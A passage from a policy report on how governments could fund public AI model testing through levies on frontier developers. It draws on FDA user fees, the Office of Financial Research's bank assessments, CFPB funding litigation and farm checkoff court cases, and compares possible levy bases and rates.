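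Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, replied that this analysis also contained clear errors in its data and left out other obvious differences between the drugs that could explain the result. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so he was defending his own agency, but the objection is serious. Reviewers may use all the available time on the drugs that worry them most, and those drugs would have more problems later whatever the deadline. Carpenter and colleagues had tried to deal with this by also comparing the drugs with ones approved after similar review times before 1992, and got similar results. But drug development also changed over those decades, which could have affected the comparison.

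There is strong evidence that deadlines affected when drugs were approved, but the evidence that they made drugs less safe is suggestive and rests on a small number of warnings and withdrawals. Even if they did, patients also gained from getting useful drugs sooner, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that the deadlines could have done more good than harm.

### Deadlines and payers are separate problems

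These studies compare drugs approved at different points in the review, nearly all under the same system of fees, so none of them measures the effect of having drug companies pay. If taxpayers had funded the FDA and Congress had imposed the same deadlines, with the same penalty for missing them, reviewers would have had the same reason to hurry. Congress has set deadlines for other agencies, including one for reassessing 700 pesticides, without relying on fees to enforce them.

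The bargain between drug companies and the FDA tied fees to review deadlines. The FDA risked losing tens of millions of dollars for staff if it missed its goals, as Carpenter and colleagues explain, so the deadlines had more force than an ordinary target. Companies that were paying for reviews also had an obvious reason to ask for speed. But a fee could come with promises about thoroughness instead, or with no promises. Psychiatric Times reports that Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn proposed "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines". This would keep the extra reviewers, whoever paid for them.

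### Does the FDA serve the companies that pay it?

The FDA and the industry negotiate each renewal and record the agency's promises in a commitment letter. For the current round, the FDA's *PDUFA VIII* lists 57 sessions with industry between 4 November 2025 and 8 January 2026, and three with patient groups, consumer advocates and others in almost the same period. These counts somewhat exaggerate the difference, because the industry talks were split among six groups that often met on the same day. But industry negotiated the text, while the other participants mostly heard about it and commented.

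One result of the bargaining is public. The FDA had suggested a $10 million penalty for companies that first test a drug in people overseas. By April 2026, the negotiators had replaced it with a fee cut of about $2 million for companies that run those first trials in the United States, according to BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026). The companies that pay the fees won this change, but the dispute was about trade policy, not drug safety.

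The goals left out of the agreement may matter more than the ones it includes. According to the minutes of an April meeting (FDA, 2026), patient and consumer groups complained that the agreement had no measures of public health to show whether the fees were producing faster, safer drugs. They also objected that the FDA excluded independent researchers from its meetings with industry about the safety of drugs already on sale. Negotiations between the FDA and the companies tend to produce targets for speed, because companies can easily check whether the FDA met a deadline, while a missed danger may not become clear for years.

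The capture argument also concerns jobs. BIO (2026), the biotechnology companies' trade association, warns that the FDA can no longer collect the fees if Congress does not renew the law in time. Because renewal comes up every five years, FDA managers have reason to keep the companies that pay the fees satisfied. At the end of fiscal 2025 the FDA had reserves for about 11.5 weeks of work, which would soften a short lapse but not a long one. Congress has long treated renewal as must-pass legislation, partly because it supports thousands of jobs, according to Pink Sheet's *Don’t Expect Abandonment Of US FDA User Fee Programs If They Sunset*. RAPS reported that in 2022, when lawmakers seemed likely to be late, FDA commissioner Robert Califf said it would be "unheard of" for them not to pass at least a temporary extension.

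Defenders of the fees answer that no payment depends on the FDA's decision. A company owes the application fee on submission, even if the FDA rejects the drug. Programme fees come only from approved drugs, but the FDA sets them to reach a fixed target, so extra products mainly lower the fee on each one rather than raise the FDA's revenue. The fees have also paid for thousands of staff whom Congress might not have funded, and Congress has the final say on the agreement, as Holland & Knight (2026) point out.

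That defence largely rebuts the accusation that companies buy approvals, but not the accusation that they influence what the FDA counts as good performance. The negotiations are good evidence of that influence.

Fees also did not protect the FDA from the executive, which cut its staff in 2025 even though companies were paying for most of the work. In February 2026 industry negotiators questioned why payroll spending from fees had risen from $918 million to $972 million in 2025 despite the cuts, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *PDUFA VIII*. The FDA had also been slow to use money meant for extra reviewers. By the end of the year its drug centre had filled one of four such posts, and its biologics centre had filled none.

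### The renewal due in September 2027

The current law expires on 30 September 2027. Its renewal looked uncertain in 2025, when the FDA's deputy commissioner, Grace Graham, echoed Health Secretary Kennedy's criticism of the fees and called for reform to restore public trust. Pink Sheet's *Debate On FDA User Fee Reauthorization Begins To Take Shape* reports that Representative Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat, defended the fees as effective. By November 2025 the administration seemed to have dropped its doubts, according to BioCentury's *As PDUFA VIII talks begin, FDA wants ‘America First’ on the table* (2025).

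The talks ended in May 2026, and the FDA published the proposed commitment letter in August. It covers fiscal 2028 to 2032 and keeps the existing goals for reviewing new drugs. Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, described it as the first deal in thirty years to be shorter and cheaper than the one before it, with less hiring. The deal reserves money for restoring the review staff to its fiscal 2025 level, as Eglovitch reports, and the FDA could spend that money only on hiring and keeping reviewers. An outside assessor would also study why so many applications fail at the first attempt.

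Some changes need legislation. One would halve the application fee for companies that run an early trial in the United States. Another would introduce a half-price fee when a company first asks to sell a drug for a common disease, if the drug had been exempt from the application fee because it treated a rare one. A third would limit the small-business waiver to companies based in the United States. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) notes that these provisions are not in the letter. According to FDA minutes, patient groups had asked the agency in May to publish the proposed legal text as well, and it said it would consider this.

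The public comment period closed on 16 October, and Congress had not passed a renewal by early December. The November elections gave Democrats control of the next Congress. Hobbs expects them to hold hearings on the drug industry but also to defend the FDA's normal procedures. A senior FDA official said the election result was unlikely to affect the renewal, according to RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*.

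### What an AI developer would be buying

A drug company pays the FDA because it cannot sell a new drug without approval, and each month of delay costs it sales. It therefore wants the FDA to be well staffed, which explains why an industry would argue for paying its own regulator. An AI developer needs no such approval in the United States or Britain. A test by CAISI or AISI may give it useful information and reassure its customers, but may also produce unfavorable results that it would rather not pay for. Developers can already choose their own outside evaluators. Few would pay a public tester voluntarily, except perhaps to qualify for government contracts.

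Making the test compulsory would not create the same incentive if developers could release their models when testing ran late. When the FDA misses a deadline, the drug stays off the market and the agency's income is at risk. Under OpenAI's proposal for compulsory testing, a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. Developers would then have no commercial reason to want CAISI to have enough staff, and might do better if it were overloaded. A fee negotiated with them would probably be too small.

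AI developers' incentive would be closer to drug companies' if they could not sell a model until testing was complete. That would bring back deadline pressure, in an industry where companies release models every few months. The FDA's proposed letter would partly address this problem by letting the agency extend a deadline once, by three months, to resolve problems found at a drug's factory. An AI testing law could allow a similar extension when a test reveals a dangerous ability that needs more work.

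### A fee for each model, or a levy on every developer

Even at the FDA, application fees bring in an unsteady income. The number of paying applications fell from 81 in fiscal 2019 to 45 in 2022, then recovered to 68 in 2025. In 2024, application fees brought in 25% less than the FDA had estimated. Total fee income was still almost exactly on target because programme fees, paid on 2,895 products that year, brought in 6% more than expected. The number of paying products never fell below 2,628 between 2019 and 2025.

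A public AI tester would have far fewer models to charge for. The invented example below assumes that testing costs $30 million a year, that five developers share any annual charge equally, and that the tester expects ten models, two from each developer.

| | Fee per model only | 80% annual charge, 20% model fees | Annual charge only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charges | $3 million per model | $4.8 million per developer and $600,000 per model | $6 million per developer |
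| Income from ten models | $30 million | $30 million | $30 million |
| Income if all five release only six models in total | $18 million | $27.6 million | $30 million |
| Income if one developer leaves | $24 million | $24 million | $24 million |

An annual charge protects the tester's income when developers release fewer models, but not when a developer leaves. The FDA faces little of the second risk because no single company provides close to a fifth of its income. If one of five equal payers left, the tester could raise the others' bills the following year, as New York can, but the remaining four would have to accept a 25% increase.

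A fee per model also gives developers some control over how much they pay. They decide whether a system is a new model or an update to an old one, and could save money by submitting fewer versions for testing. Under an annual charge, submitting another version costs nothing extra, so the tester would need its own rules for choosing which versions to test. The tester could also spend the money on work that no developer had ordered, such as retesting a released model after someone finds a new way around its safeguards.

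FDA staff record their hours by activity so that drug companies' fees pay only for time spent on drug review. CAISI could limit its spending of levy money in the same way, so that American developers don't pay for its studies of Chinese models.

Five AI developers negotiating over their tester's goals would have more power than the drug companies do, because each would supply a large part of the budget. Congress could let the testing body set its own goals, and consult developers in public along with everyone else. It could also measure the quality of the tests as well as their speed, for example by counting the dangerous abilities that outsiders find in models that have passed. Congress could still review the levy every five years, with the old rate continuing automatically if it missed the deadline. A missed deadline would then not threaten the testers' jobs, and developers would gain nothing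 from delaying the renewal.

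## Two American levies that pay for research

Drug companies' fees depend on a yearly vote in Congress and come with goals that the companies help to write. Neither is true of the fees that the largest American banks pay for the Office of Financial Research (OFR), a part of the Treasury Department that studies threats to the financial system. The OFR bills the banks for whatever it spends. Even so, the Treasury has cut most of the OFR's staff since 2025. American farmers also pay for research, through levies called checkoffs. Some have sued under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people pay for speech they disagree with. AI developers could use the same argument.

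### How the banks' fee works

Congress created OFR in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, its main response to the 2008 financial crisis, because officials had discovered how little they knew about lending outside ordinary banks. OFR collects data and does research for the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. Brookings' *What is the Office of Financial Research?* lists the first data on parts of the repo market among OFR's main achievements. Firms borrow about $12 trillion in that market for short periods, using securities as collateral. OFR cannot tell a bank how to behave, just as CAISI and AISI cannot stop a developer from releasing a model.

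The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, paid OFR's costs for the first two years. Since then the Treasury has had to charge fees equal to the office's total expenses, which include the Council's costs. The fee first applied to bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. A 2018 law raised the threshold to $250 billion but kept the fee for smaller banks that regulators consider important to the global financial system.

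The Treasury collects the fee twice a year. Like Ofcom, it sets the rate by dividing the amount it needs by the payers' combined base, which here is their assessable assets. *Treasury's Assessment Program*, from the Office of Financial Research, lists every rate up to March 2025, when the Treasury needed $56.76 million from banks with a combined $20.4 trillion in assets. The rate was $2.78 per million dollars, so a bank with $1 trillion in assets owed about $2.78 million for six months.

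Congress shrank this base on purpose. As the higher threshold took effect, assessable assets fell from $17.8 trillion in September 2019 to $14.3 trillion in March 2020, so the rate rose by a third even though the amount the Treasury needed rose by 7%. The remaining banks could easily afford the increase, and growth in their assets has since more than restored the base. A levy on AI developers would have less room for exemptions, because it would start with only a few payers.

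### Cutting an office that costs taxpayers nothing

Spending and staff at the Office of Financial Research (OFR) grew under President Biden and then fell sharply. The figures below come from its *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report FY 2027*. Staff are counted in full-time equivalents, which measure paid time over the whole year.

| Fiscal year | Spending ($ million) | Staff |
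|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 70.5 | 111 |
| 2022 | 76.7 | 119 |
| 2023 | 98.9 | 134 |
| 2024 | 119.1 | 162 |
| 2025 | 100.5 | 189 |
| 2026 (estimate) | 85.5 | 72 |
| 2027 (estimate) | 62.0 | 72 |

OFR's staff began to shrink during 2025, though the 2025 staff figure doesn't show it. The office had 205 employees in January 2025 and 109 at the end of September, according to Kutler's *U.S. Treasury's Office of Financial Research Faces Cuts* (2026). Many employees had accepted an offer of several months' paid leave in return for resigning, and they probably still counted as staff while on leave. On 2 March 2026 the Treasury announced layoffs to cut the total to about 70, according to Government Executive's *A federal office designed to stave off the next financial crisis* (2026).

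Government Executive points out that these cuts do not reduce the federal deficit. The fees must equal OFR's expenses, so the savings go to the banks. The office expects their payments to fall from $94.2 million in fiscal 2025 to $52.0 million in 2027. The banks also had to pay for the downsizing through OFR's 2026 budget, which included about $23.5 million in one-off costs such as severance, more than a quarter of the total.

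OFR has some formal protection from the Treasury, since its director has a six-year term and only has to consult the Treasury Secretary about the budget. But the President can dismiss the director at will, no director has completed a term, and the Senate has not confirmed one since 2022. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025) finds that the office's budget has followed changes of administration throughout its history. Under the first Trump administration, its workforce fell from 210 to 152 in one year, and by 2024 its budget was about twice its 2019 level.

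Congress had tried to cut the office and failed. In 2025 the House voted to cap the yearly fees, which were raising $124 million, at the Council's average budget of about $16 million. The Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the provision did not belong in a budget bill that could pass by a simple majority. The executive branch then made deep cuts to the office without a new law.

There is a case for a smaller office. Senator Ted Cruz, who has introduced several bills to abolish it, argues that its work is redundant and that nobody oversees its fees properly. The Congressional Research Service agrees that the Federal Reserve and academics publish similar research, although another agency would have to take over some of the repo data collection. More than 50 former officials and academics, including two former Federal Reserve chairs, wrote to Congress in June 2025 opposing deep cuts.

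The law requires OFR to have a data centre and a research centre. The Treasury's plan keeps both but cuts the data centre from 29 staff to 10 and the research centre from 40 to 24. OFR lost 47% of its workforce in fiscal 2025, yet reported that it had exceeded its targets that year, answering all of the Council's requests on time and updating 99% of its monitoring tools. Neither target measures whether OFR finds new risks or publishes its findings, and Government Executive reports that the administration has worked to limit what the office publishes.

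In January 2026 Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, introduced a bill that would set a minimum budget and staff for the office. An AI testing law could do the same, but it should also specify the work, such as testing every covered model and publishing the results by a set date. A court can much more easily tell whether an agency has published a report than whether its research centre is big enough.

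### What the Appropriations Clause requires

The Appropriations Clause of the US Constitution lets money leave the Treasury only under an appropriation made by law. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled on what the clause requires, in a case about the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which Dodd-Frank also created. The CFPB regulates loans, credit cards and other financial products. Its money comes from the Federal Reserve's earnings rather than a levy, but like OFR it needs no yearly vote by Congress. Its director decides how much is "reasonably necessary", up to a ceiling that rises with public employees' pay.

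Trade associations for payday lenders, which the CFPB regulates, argued that the bureau's funding was not an appropriation, and the Fifth Circuit agreed in 2022. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling by seven votes to two in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Association of America, Ltd.* (2024). Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that an appropriation is any law that authorises spending from a specified source of public money for designated purposes.

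The associations objected that the CFPB chose its own amount, but the first Congress had often granted sums "not exceeding" a limit and let officials decide how much to spend. They also objected that the funding never expired, and Thomas replied that the Constitution sets a time limit only on appropriations for the army, and that early Congresses had let the Customs Service and the Post Office fund themselves indefinitely from the money they collected. Finally, the associations argued that Congress could now free every civilian agency from yearly funding votes. The majority answered that the clause requires only that a law identify the money's source and purpose. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Neil Gorsuch, dissented because he thought this left an agency free to pay for its own agenda without Congress's control.

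An AI levy could easily meet this test if the law named the source (assessments on large frontier developers) and the purpose (testing their models). The Post Office resembles a levy-funded program more closely than it resembles the CFPB, because it too was funded by the people who paid its charges. The clause governs only an agency's permission to spend, so the law would also have to satisfy the nondelegation doctrine, which limits the agency's discretion in setting the charge.

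### What happened to the CFPB after it won

A year later, Congress used the 2025 budget law to lower the CFPB's ceiling from 12% to 6.5% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for pay growth. The Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget* (2026) calculates that this cut the 2025 limit from $823 million to $446 million. Critics of a standing appropriation can change it only when they have a majority, as they did in 2025.

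In February 2025 the CFPB's acting director, Russell Vought, declined to ask the Federal Reserve for any more money that year and ran down the bureau's reserves instead. The Justice Department then argued that the bureau could not legally request funds, because the Federal Reserve was losing money and so had no "combined earnings" to share. Cooley's *Judge Rules CFPB's Refusal to Request Funding Violates Preliminary Injunction* describes how a federal judge rejected that argument in December 2025, in a case the employees' union had brought to stop mass layoffs.

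Vought has since asked for money, but only as much as he thinks the court order requires. His requests for the last three quarters of fiscal 2026 totaled $272.5 million, against a ceiling of about $467 million. In the most recent one, *Funds Transfer Request, FY 2026 Quarter 4*, Vought (2026) told the Federal Reserve that he believed the bureau could do its job with a significantly smaller budget.

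The bureau's staff fell from 1,758 in fiscal 2024 to 1,174 in March 2026. That June an appeals court upheld the ban on dismissing nearly two-thirds of the staff (Berry, 2026, *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*). In July a judge approved an agreement between the bureau and the union to freeze the layoffs until the Senate confirms a permanent director (Berry, 2026, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*).

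The courts slowed the cuts, but mainly because the union had sued over jobs. The funding law lets the director decide how much the bureau needs, which is a weak safeguard when the director wants a smaller bureau. A law for AI testing could avoid this by setting the yearly amount with a formula and requiring the Treasury to transfer it without a request from any official.

### Mushrooms, beef and the First Amendment

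A checkoff is a compulsory charge on a farm product. A board of producers spends the money on research and promotion under the Agriculture Department's supervision. Since the 1980s, cattle owners have paid a dollar for every animal sold, and the money funded the slogan "Beef. It's What's for Dinner." A 1990 law set up a similar board for mushrooms and let it charge larger growers and importers up to a cent a pound.

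The constitutional objection is that the right to speak includes a right to stay silent, a principle the Supreme Court has extended to money. In the 1970s it ruled that a public-sector union could not make non-members pay for its political causes, and in *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018) it barred unions from charging those workers at all. A company forced to pay for a message it rejects is in a similar position, even if it can still spend the rest of its money on its own speech.

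United Foods, a Tennessee mushroom grower, refused to pay the mushroom checkoff because the board's advertisements promoted mushrooms in general, while the company wanted customers to think its own were better. In *United States v. United Foods* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled for the company by six votes to three. Four years earlier the Court had upheld compulsory advertising charges on California peaches, nectarines and plums, but those growers belonged to a wider scheme that regulated how they marketed their fruit and exempted them from some competition law. Mushroom growers competed freely, and nearly all the checkoff money went on advertising. Justice Anthony Kennedy concluded that the government could not compel a payment whose main purpose was speech.

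Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought it strange that surrounding a levy with more regulation should make it more lawful. His objection is reasonable, but the distinction matters for AI. Developers compete freely, as mushroom growers do, so a levy that paid only for research and publications would resemble the mushroom checkoff. A charge that supported a compulsory testing system would have a regulatory purpose apart from speech.

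The government also argued that the mushroom advertisements were its own speech, but it raised the argument too late for the Court to consider it. The government won the beef case, *Johanns v. Livestock Marketing Association* (2005), with the same argument. Some ranchers had objected that generic advertising undercut their efforts to sell American or specially bred beef as superior. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that people have no First Amendment right to refuse to fund the government's own speech, whether through general taxes or a charge on their industry.

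Scalia counted the beef campaign as government speech, even though producers helped write the advertisements, because Congress and the Agriculture Secretary had set its message and the Secretary had final authority over "every word used in every promotional campaign". Justice David Souter argued in dissent that the public could not hold the government responsible for advertisements that credited "America's Beef Producers". The majority left open whether a rancher could win by showing that viewers attributed the message to him personally.

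During a later case about state beef councils, the department signed agreements that gave it more power over the councils' promotions. In 2021 a federal appeals court held that this power was enough to make the promotions government speech.

### Boards that spend the payers' money

Official approval of the checkoff's messages has not guaranteed that its money is spent properly. In 2010 outside accountants found that the beef board's main contractor, the National Cattlemen's Beef Association, had charged the checkoff for expenses it should have paid itself, and the association repaid more than $200,000. The association also lobbies, and the law forbids spending checkoff money on lobbying, so the board has to make sure that lobbying and checkoff work have separate budgets.

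In 2012 the Agriculture Department's inspector general called for tighter controls over the boards. GAO found in 2017 that supervision had improved but that the department did not consistently review subcontracts or check that boards had posted key documents on their websites. Emails published in 2015 showed the American Egg Board working against a start-up that sold egg-free mayonnaise.

Unlike at OFR, the payers choose the research that these boards fund. The beef checkoff helped pay for a clinical trial, published in 2012, which found that a heart-healthy diet containing lean beef lowered cholesterol. The trial may well be sound, but a board of cattle owners has little reason to commission one that might find the opposite. Critics saw the same problem in gambling research funded by operators. If Congress let frontier developers run an AI levy this way, they could also use it against smaller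 rivals.

### Research that criticises the companies paying for it

If a levy paid for a study showing that one developer's safeguards fail, or that companies should stop training larger models, the developer might sue on the grounds that the government had made it pay for an attack on itself. Under the precedents, having to fund criticism is no worse than having to fund unwanted praise. In the beef case, the harm that the advertising did to the ranchers' brands gave them no stronger right to avoid paying for it.

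The closest precedent is California's tobacco tax, which voters raised in 1988, reserving part of the money for health education, including advertisements that portrayed the industry as deceitful. In *R.J. Reynolds Tobacco v. Shewry* (2004), a federal appeals court rejected the companies' claim that the tax made them subsidise speech against themselves, because the advertisements were the state's own speech. The FDA has also used fees from tobacco companies to pay for a national campaign against teenage smoking.

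An AI levy would therefore be safest if a government institute such as CAISI published the results under its own name, without a line like "funded by America's AI developers", which would invite the claim that the Court left open in 2005. The institute could also publish criticism of a payer without giving the payer a right to reply, although allowing a reply would be fair and might catch mistakes.

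The government-speech defence rests on official control, and an administration with the power to approve every word could hold back findings it disliked. CAISI's silence in 2026 suggests that this is a real danger. However, a report written by civil servants as part of their legal duties counts as government speech even without a minister's approval. Congress could require the institute's scientists to publish their test results, allow officials to withhold only dangerous technical details, and still rely on the beef ruling. Government statisticians already publish unemployment figures that ministers dislike.

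Grants to universities are harder to defend this way, because a professor's paper is not the government's message. *Board of Regents v. Southworth* (2000) may offer another defence. In that case, the Supreme Court let the University of Wisconsin charge students a compulsory fee that supported political groups some of them opposed, provided that the university distributed the money without favouring any viewpoint. A research council that judged applications on scientific merit, as UKRI does in Britain, could argue that it met the same condition. It could invite research on the subject of AI's dangers, but could not require applicants to conclude that the dangers are large.

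*Southworth* concerned a university, though, and the Court has never decided whether its reasoning covers an industry levy. Federal science grants have long paid for research that some taxpayers reject without creating this problem, because no one can trace their own taxes to a particular paper. If only five developers paid into an earmarked fund, each could come close to tracing its money that way. Paying for university grants from general taxation would remove most of the risk.

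A levy would be hardest to defend in court if the money went to a private non-profit that published its own opinions. If Congress sent levy money to an organisation like METR, and METR used it to argue for stricter laws, developers could rely directly on *United Foods*. Since *Janus*, the government would probably have to show that it could not achieve its aim with a much smaller burden on speech, and it could hardly show that when a government institute could publish the research instead.

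A non-profit could still do the testing as a contractor. The institute would set the questions, check the results and publish them, and the non-profit would pay for any campaigning with other money. This would resemble the beef board's use of a trade association, so the institute would need to audit the contractor's costs and subcontracts. Limiting levy-funded reports to test results would also help. A finding that a model gave usable instructions for a cyberattack in 40 of 100 attempts is a fact about a product that the government has reason to examine, and is much easier to defend than a recommendation to ban the model.

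## What a levy on frontier developers could raise, and on what base

Public AI testing would cost developers very little. Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). At that pace, a charge of 0.15% on Anthropic's sales alone would raise $100 million a year, as much as the most generous 2026 proposal would give CAISI. It is much harder to choose a base that developers can't easily avoid and that will still work in five years, especially when only about five companies would pay.

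### Plans to make developers pay for testing

The most specific plan, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), is voluntary. It proposes that the leading companies pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. Capital spending is money spent on things that last for years, such as data centres and chips. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose outside testers and pay them, so a developer could not drop a tester whose findings it disliked.

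They estimated contributions of about $10 million to $50 million per company, based on capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion at the top companies. Those spending figures seem to be totals that include warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud computing, so a charge on AI spending alone would raise less. They modeled the fund on TÜV, the German safety inspection system, which began when more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect boilers after a brewery's steam boiler exploded in 1865. That association also insured its members' boilers, whereas a developer that left the AI fund would lose little except goodwill.

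Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, wants to license AI companies much as the United States licenses national banks. She released an outline in October 2026 but had not introduced a bill by late November. Under the outline, as described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), a company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress's approval to operate, and a smaller one would need a charter from a new federal authority. Charter fees would fund the authority, which would also manage federal testing.

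The fees that national banks pay their supervisor are a strong legal precedent for this plan. But charters would need renewal only every ten years, so the authority would have to either charge a yearly fee as well or wait a decade between payments. The outline also doesn't define "AI company", so nobody can yet calculate the levy's base.

In August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published another plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. Government examiners would test every covered developer's models, and licensed private verifiers might join them later. Developers would pay for the verifiers through a fund run by the regulator, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. ARI wants "dedicated funding" for the government examiners but does not specify its source. The part of the plan that most resembles a levy would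 pay private firms, and the government examiners might still depend on appropriations.

The closest proposal to a user fee for CAISI is in the Great American AI Act, the discussion draft that would also authorise $100 million a year for the centre. Roll Call reports that CAISI could keep the fees it charged for licensing private verifiers in addition to that money. The verifiers would presumably recover the cost from developers. The draft would also end CAISI's authority after three years, which makes it a poor basis for long-term funding. No similar plan for Britain's AISI seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

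### What the developers want

Three leading developers published policy proposals in June 2026, and each favours a different way of paying. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) asks Congress to give CAISI "sufficient funding" and to let it make grants to independent testing organisations. It proposes no levy or fee, so taxpayers would pay.

Anthropic (2026) suggests either government funding or a pooled industry fund, so that independent evaluators don't depend financially on any one developer. It would also have a government agency rate the evaluators and perhaps assign them to developers at random. Anthropic also thinks a public testing body could eventually replace private evaluators. The proposal is compatible with a levy but doesn't include one.

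Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) goes furthest towards industry funding. It proposes a private regulator, modelled partly on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. Developers would have to join once they had built a frontier model, and the regulator would set standards and oversee yearly audits. It could pay market salaries, which CAISI can't, but developers' representatives would sit on its board alongside independent directors. A federal agency could veto its decisions. After the USAC ruling, such a body would need express authority from Congress, and the federal agency should set its charges.

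Each company's position partly fits its interests. Appropriations would cost OpenAI nothing beyond its ordinary taxes, and Google would have a say in the body that regulated it.

| Plan | What companies would pay | Who would hold the money | What it would pay for | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koivula and Tlaie | 0.05% of AI capital spending | Independent non-profit | Outside testers | Voluntary |
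| Jayapal | Charter fees | New federal authority | Licensing and federal testing | Outline of a law |
| ARI | Examination fees | Regulator | Private verifiers | Outline of a law |
| Google | Industry funding, formula open | Private regulator under federal oversight | Standards and oversight of audits | Outline of a law |
| Great American AI Act | Licence fees, paid by verifiers | CAISI | CAISI's work | Discussion draft |

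### AI taxes with other purposes

Members of Congress have proposed bolder taxes on AI, but not to pay for testing. In the summer of 2026 Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed a tax on tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes and that developers count when they bill customers. The money would go to housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Senator Bernie Sanders wants a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, which they would pay in their own shares (PYMNTS, 2026, *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*). Senator Mark Kelly's "AI Horizon Fund" would also take money from the industry, but he has not settled on a tax, according to the Tax Foundation.

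Ramzanali (2026) lists options for taxing AI in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, written for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy group. They include taxes on AI revenue, tokens, chips and training data, and a wider universal service fund. He describes their aims as raising general revenue, making data centres pay for their local costs, discouraging layoffs and limiting corporate power.

Some earlier proposals came from people who wanted to slow AI development. One would multiply the number of a model's parameters (the values adjusted during training) by the amount of data used to train it, and charge for everything above an exempt amount. The charge would be very high for large general models and close to zero for a model such as a small one that detects skin cancer. Safety research was one of several possible uses for the money.

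A tax that slows AI development also shrinks its own base. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* makes this point about AI taxes in general, and adds that a tax that raises a lot of money probably can't slow AI much. A levy that funds testing needs steady income, so its rate should be too low to affect what developers build. A separate tax or a direct limit would be a better way to slow development.

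### What rate would a levy need?

A 0.1% levy on $100 billion of combined revenue would raise $100 million. Anthropic's figures suggest that $100 billion is too low. Its third-quarter revenue is equivalent to $68 billion a year, so four other developers would need to average only $8 billion each in AI revenue to bring the total to $100 billion.

The other developers' AI revenue is harder to establish, mostly because Google and Meta earn theirs within much larger businesses. The table below therefore shows the rate under three assumptions about Anthropic's share of the total, for the $27 million that NIST requested for CAISI in fiscal 2027 and for the $100 million in the Great American AI Act.

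| Anthropic's share of developers' AI revenue | Combined revenue | Rate to raise $27 million | Rate to raise $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | $136 billion | 0.020% | 0.074% |
| A third | $204 billion | 0.013% | 0.049% |
| A quarter | $272 billion | 0.010% | 0.037% |

If developers passed on a charge of 0.049%, a $20 monthly subscription would cost about one cent more. Britain's online casinos pay 1.1% of their gross gambling yield, more than 20 times that rate. Affordability is therefore a weak objection to a levy of this size, even for companies that lose money. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in November to sell shares to the public, offers about 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, which would raise between $56 billion and $63 billion.

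Capital spending would also be a large enough base to raise $100 million. At Koivula and Tlaie's rate of 0.05%, that would take $200 billion of spending, or $40 billion from each of five companies, which is well within the range they gave in 2025.

Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that METR used $400,000 worth of tokens in a single investigation, into a hack of the AI model-sharing site Hugging Face. At that rate, a $100 million budget would cover the tokens for only 250 investigations, with nothing left for salaries. OpenAI covered the cost of the tokens in the METR investigation, and a levy could end that kind of dependence on the company whose models are under examination.

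### Comparing four bases

| Base | Ease of measurement | How a developer could avoid it | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI revenue | Good for specialist developers, poor for conglomerates | Bundle AI with other products | Fast so far, but a price war could shrink it |
| Capital spending | Good in total, harder for AI alone | Rent computing power instead of buying it | Fast, but could fall sharply when companies stop building |
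| Training compute | Developers know it, but outsiders struggle to check it | Under-report it or train in another country | Rises with larger models and falls with better methods |
| Tokens sold | Good for paid use, since developers bill by the token | Redefine the token or leave some uncounted | Volume rises quickly, but so does efficiency |

A levy on capital spending can miss developers that rent their computing power. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing power, and Rijo attributes its third-quarter loss to $5 billion of short-term computing. If another company owns the data centre, that company records the capital spending and Anthropic records a running cost. The levy would then charge cloud companies for Anthropic's models and might charge Anthropic very little. Counting rented computing power would close this gap. At 0.05%, Anthropic's commitments would yield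 about $448 million over the years in which it pays them.

Profit is an even worse base. Anthropic's revenue rose between the second and third quarters, but it went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. A cap of 0.05% of profit, like the EU's, would have limited its charge to about $487,000 for the second quarter and nothing for the third. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable.

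Revenue could fall too. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported slower growth, though from a very high rate. But revenue has the advantage that auditors already check it, and investors would punish a listed developer that understated it to reduce its levy.

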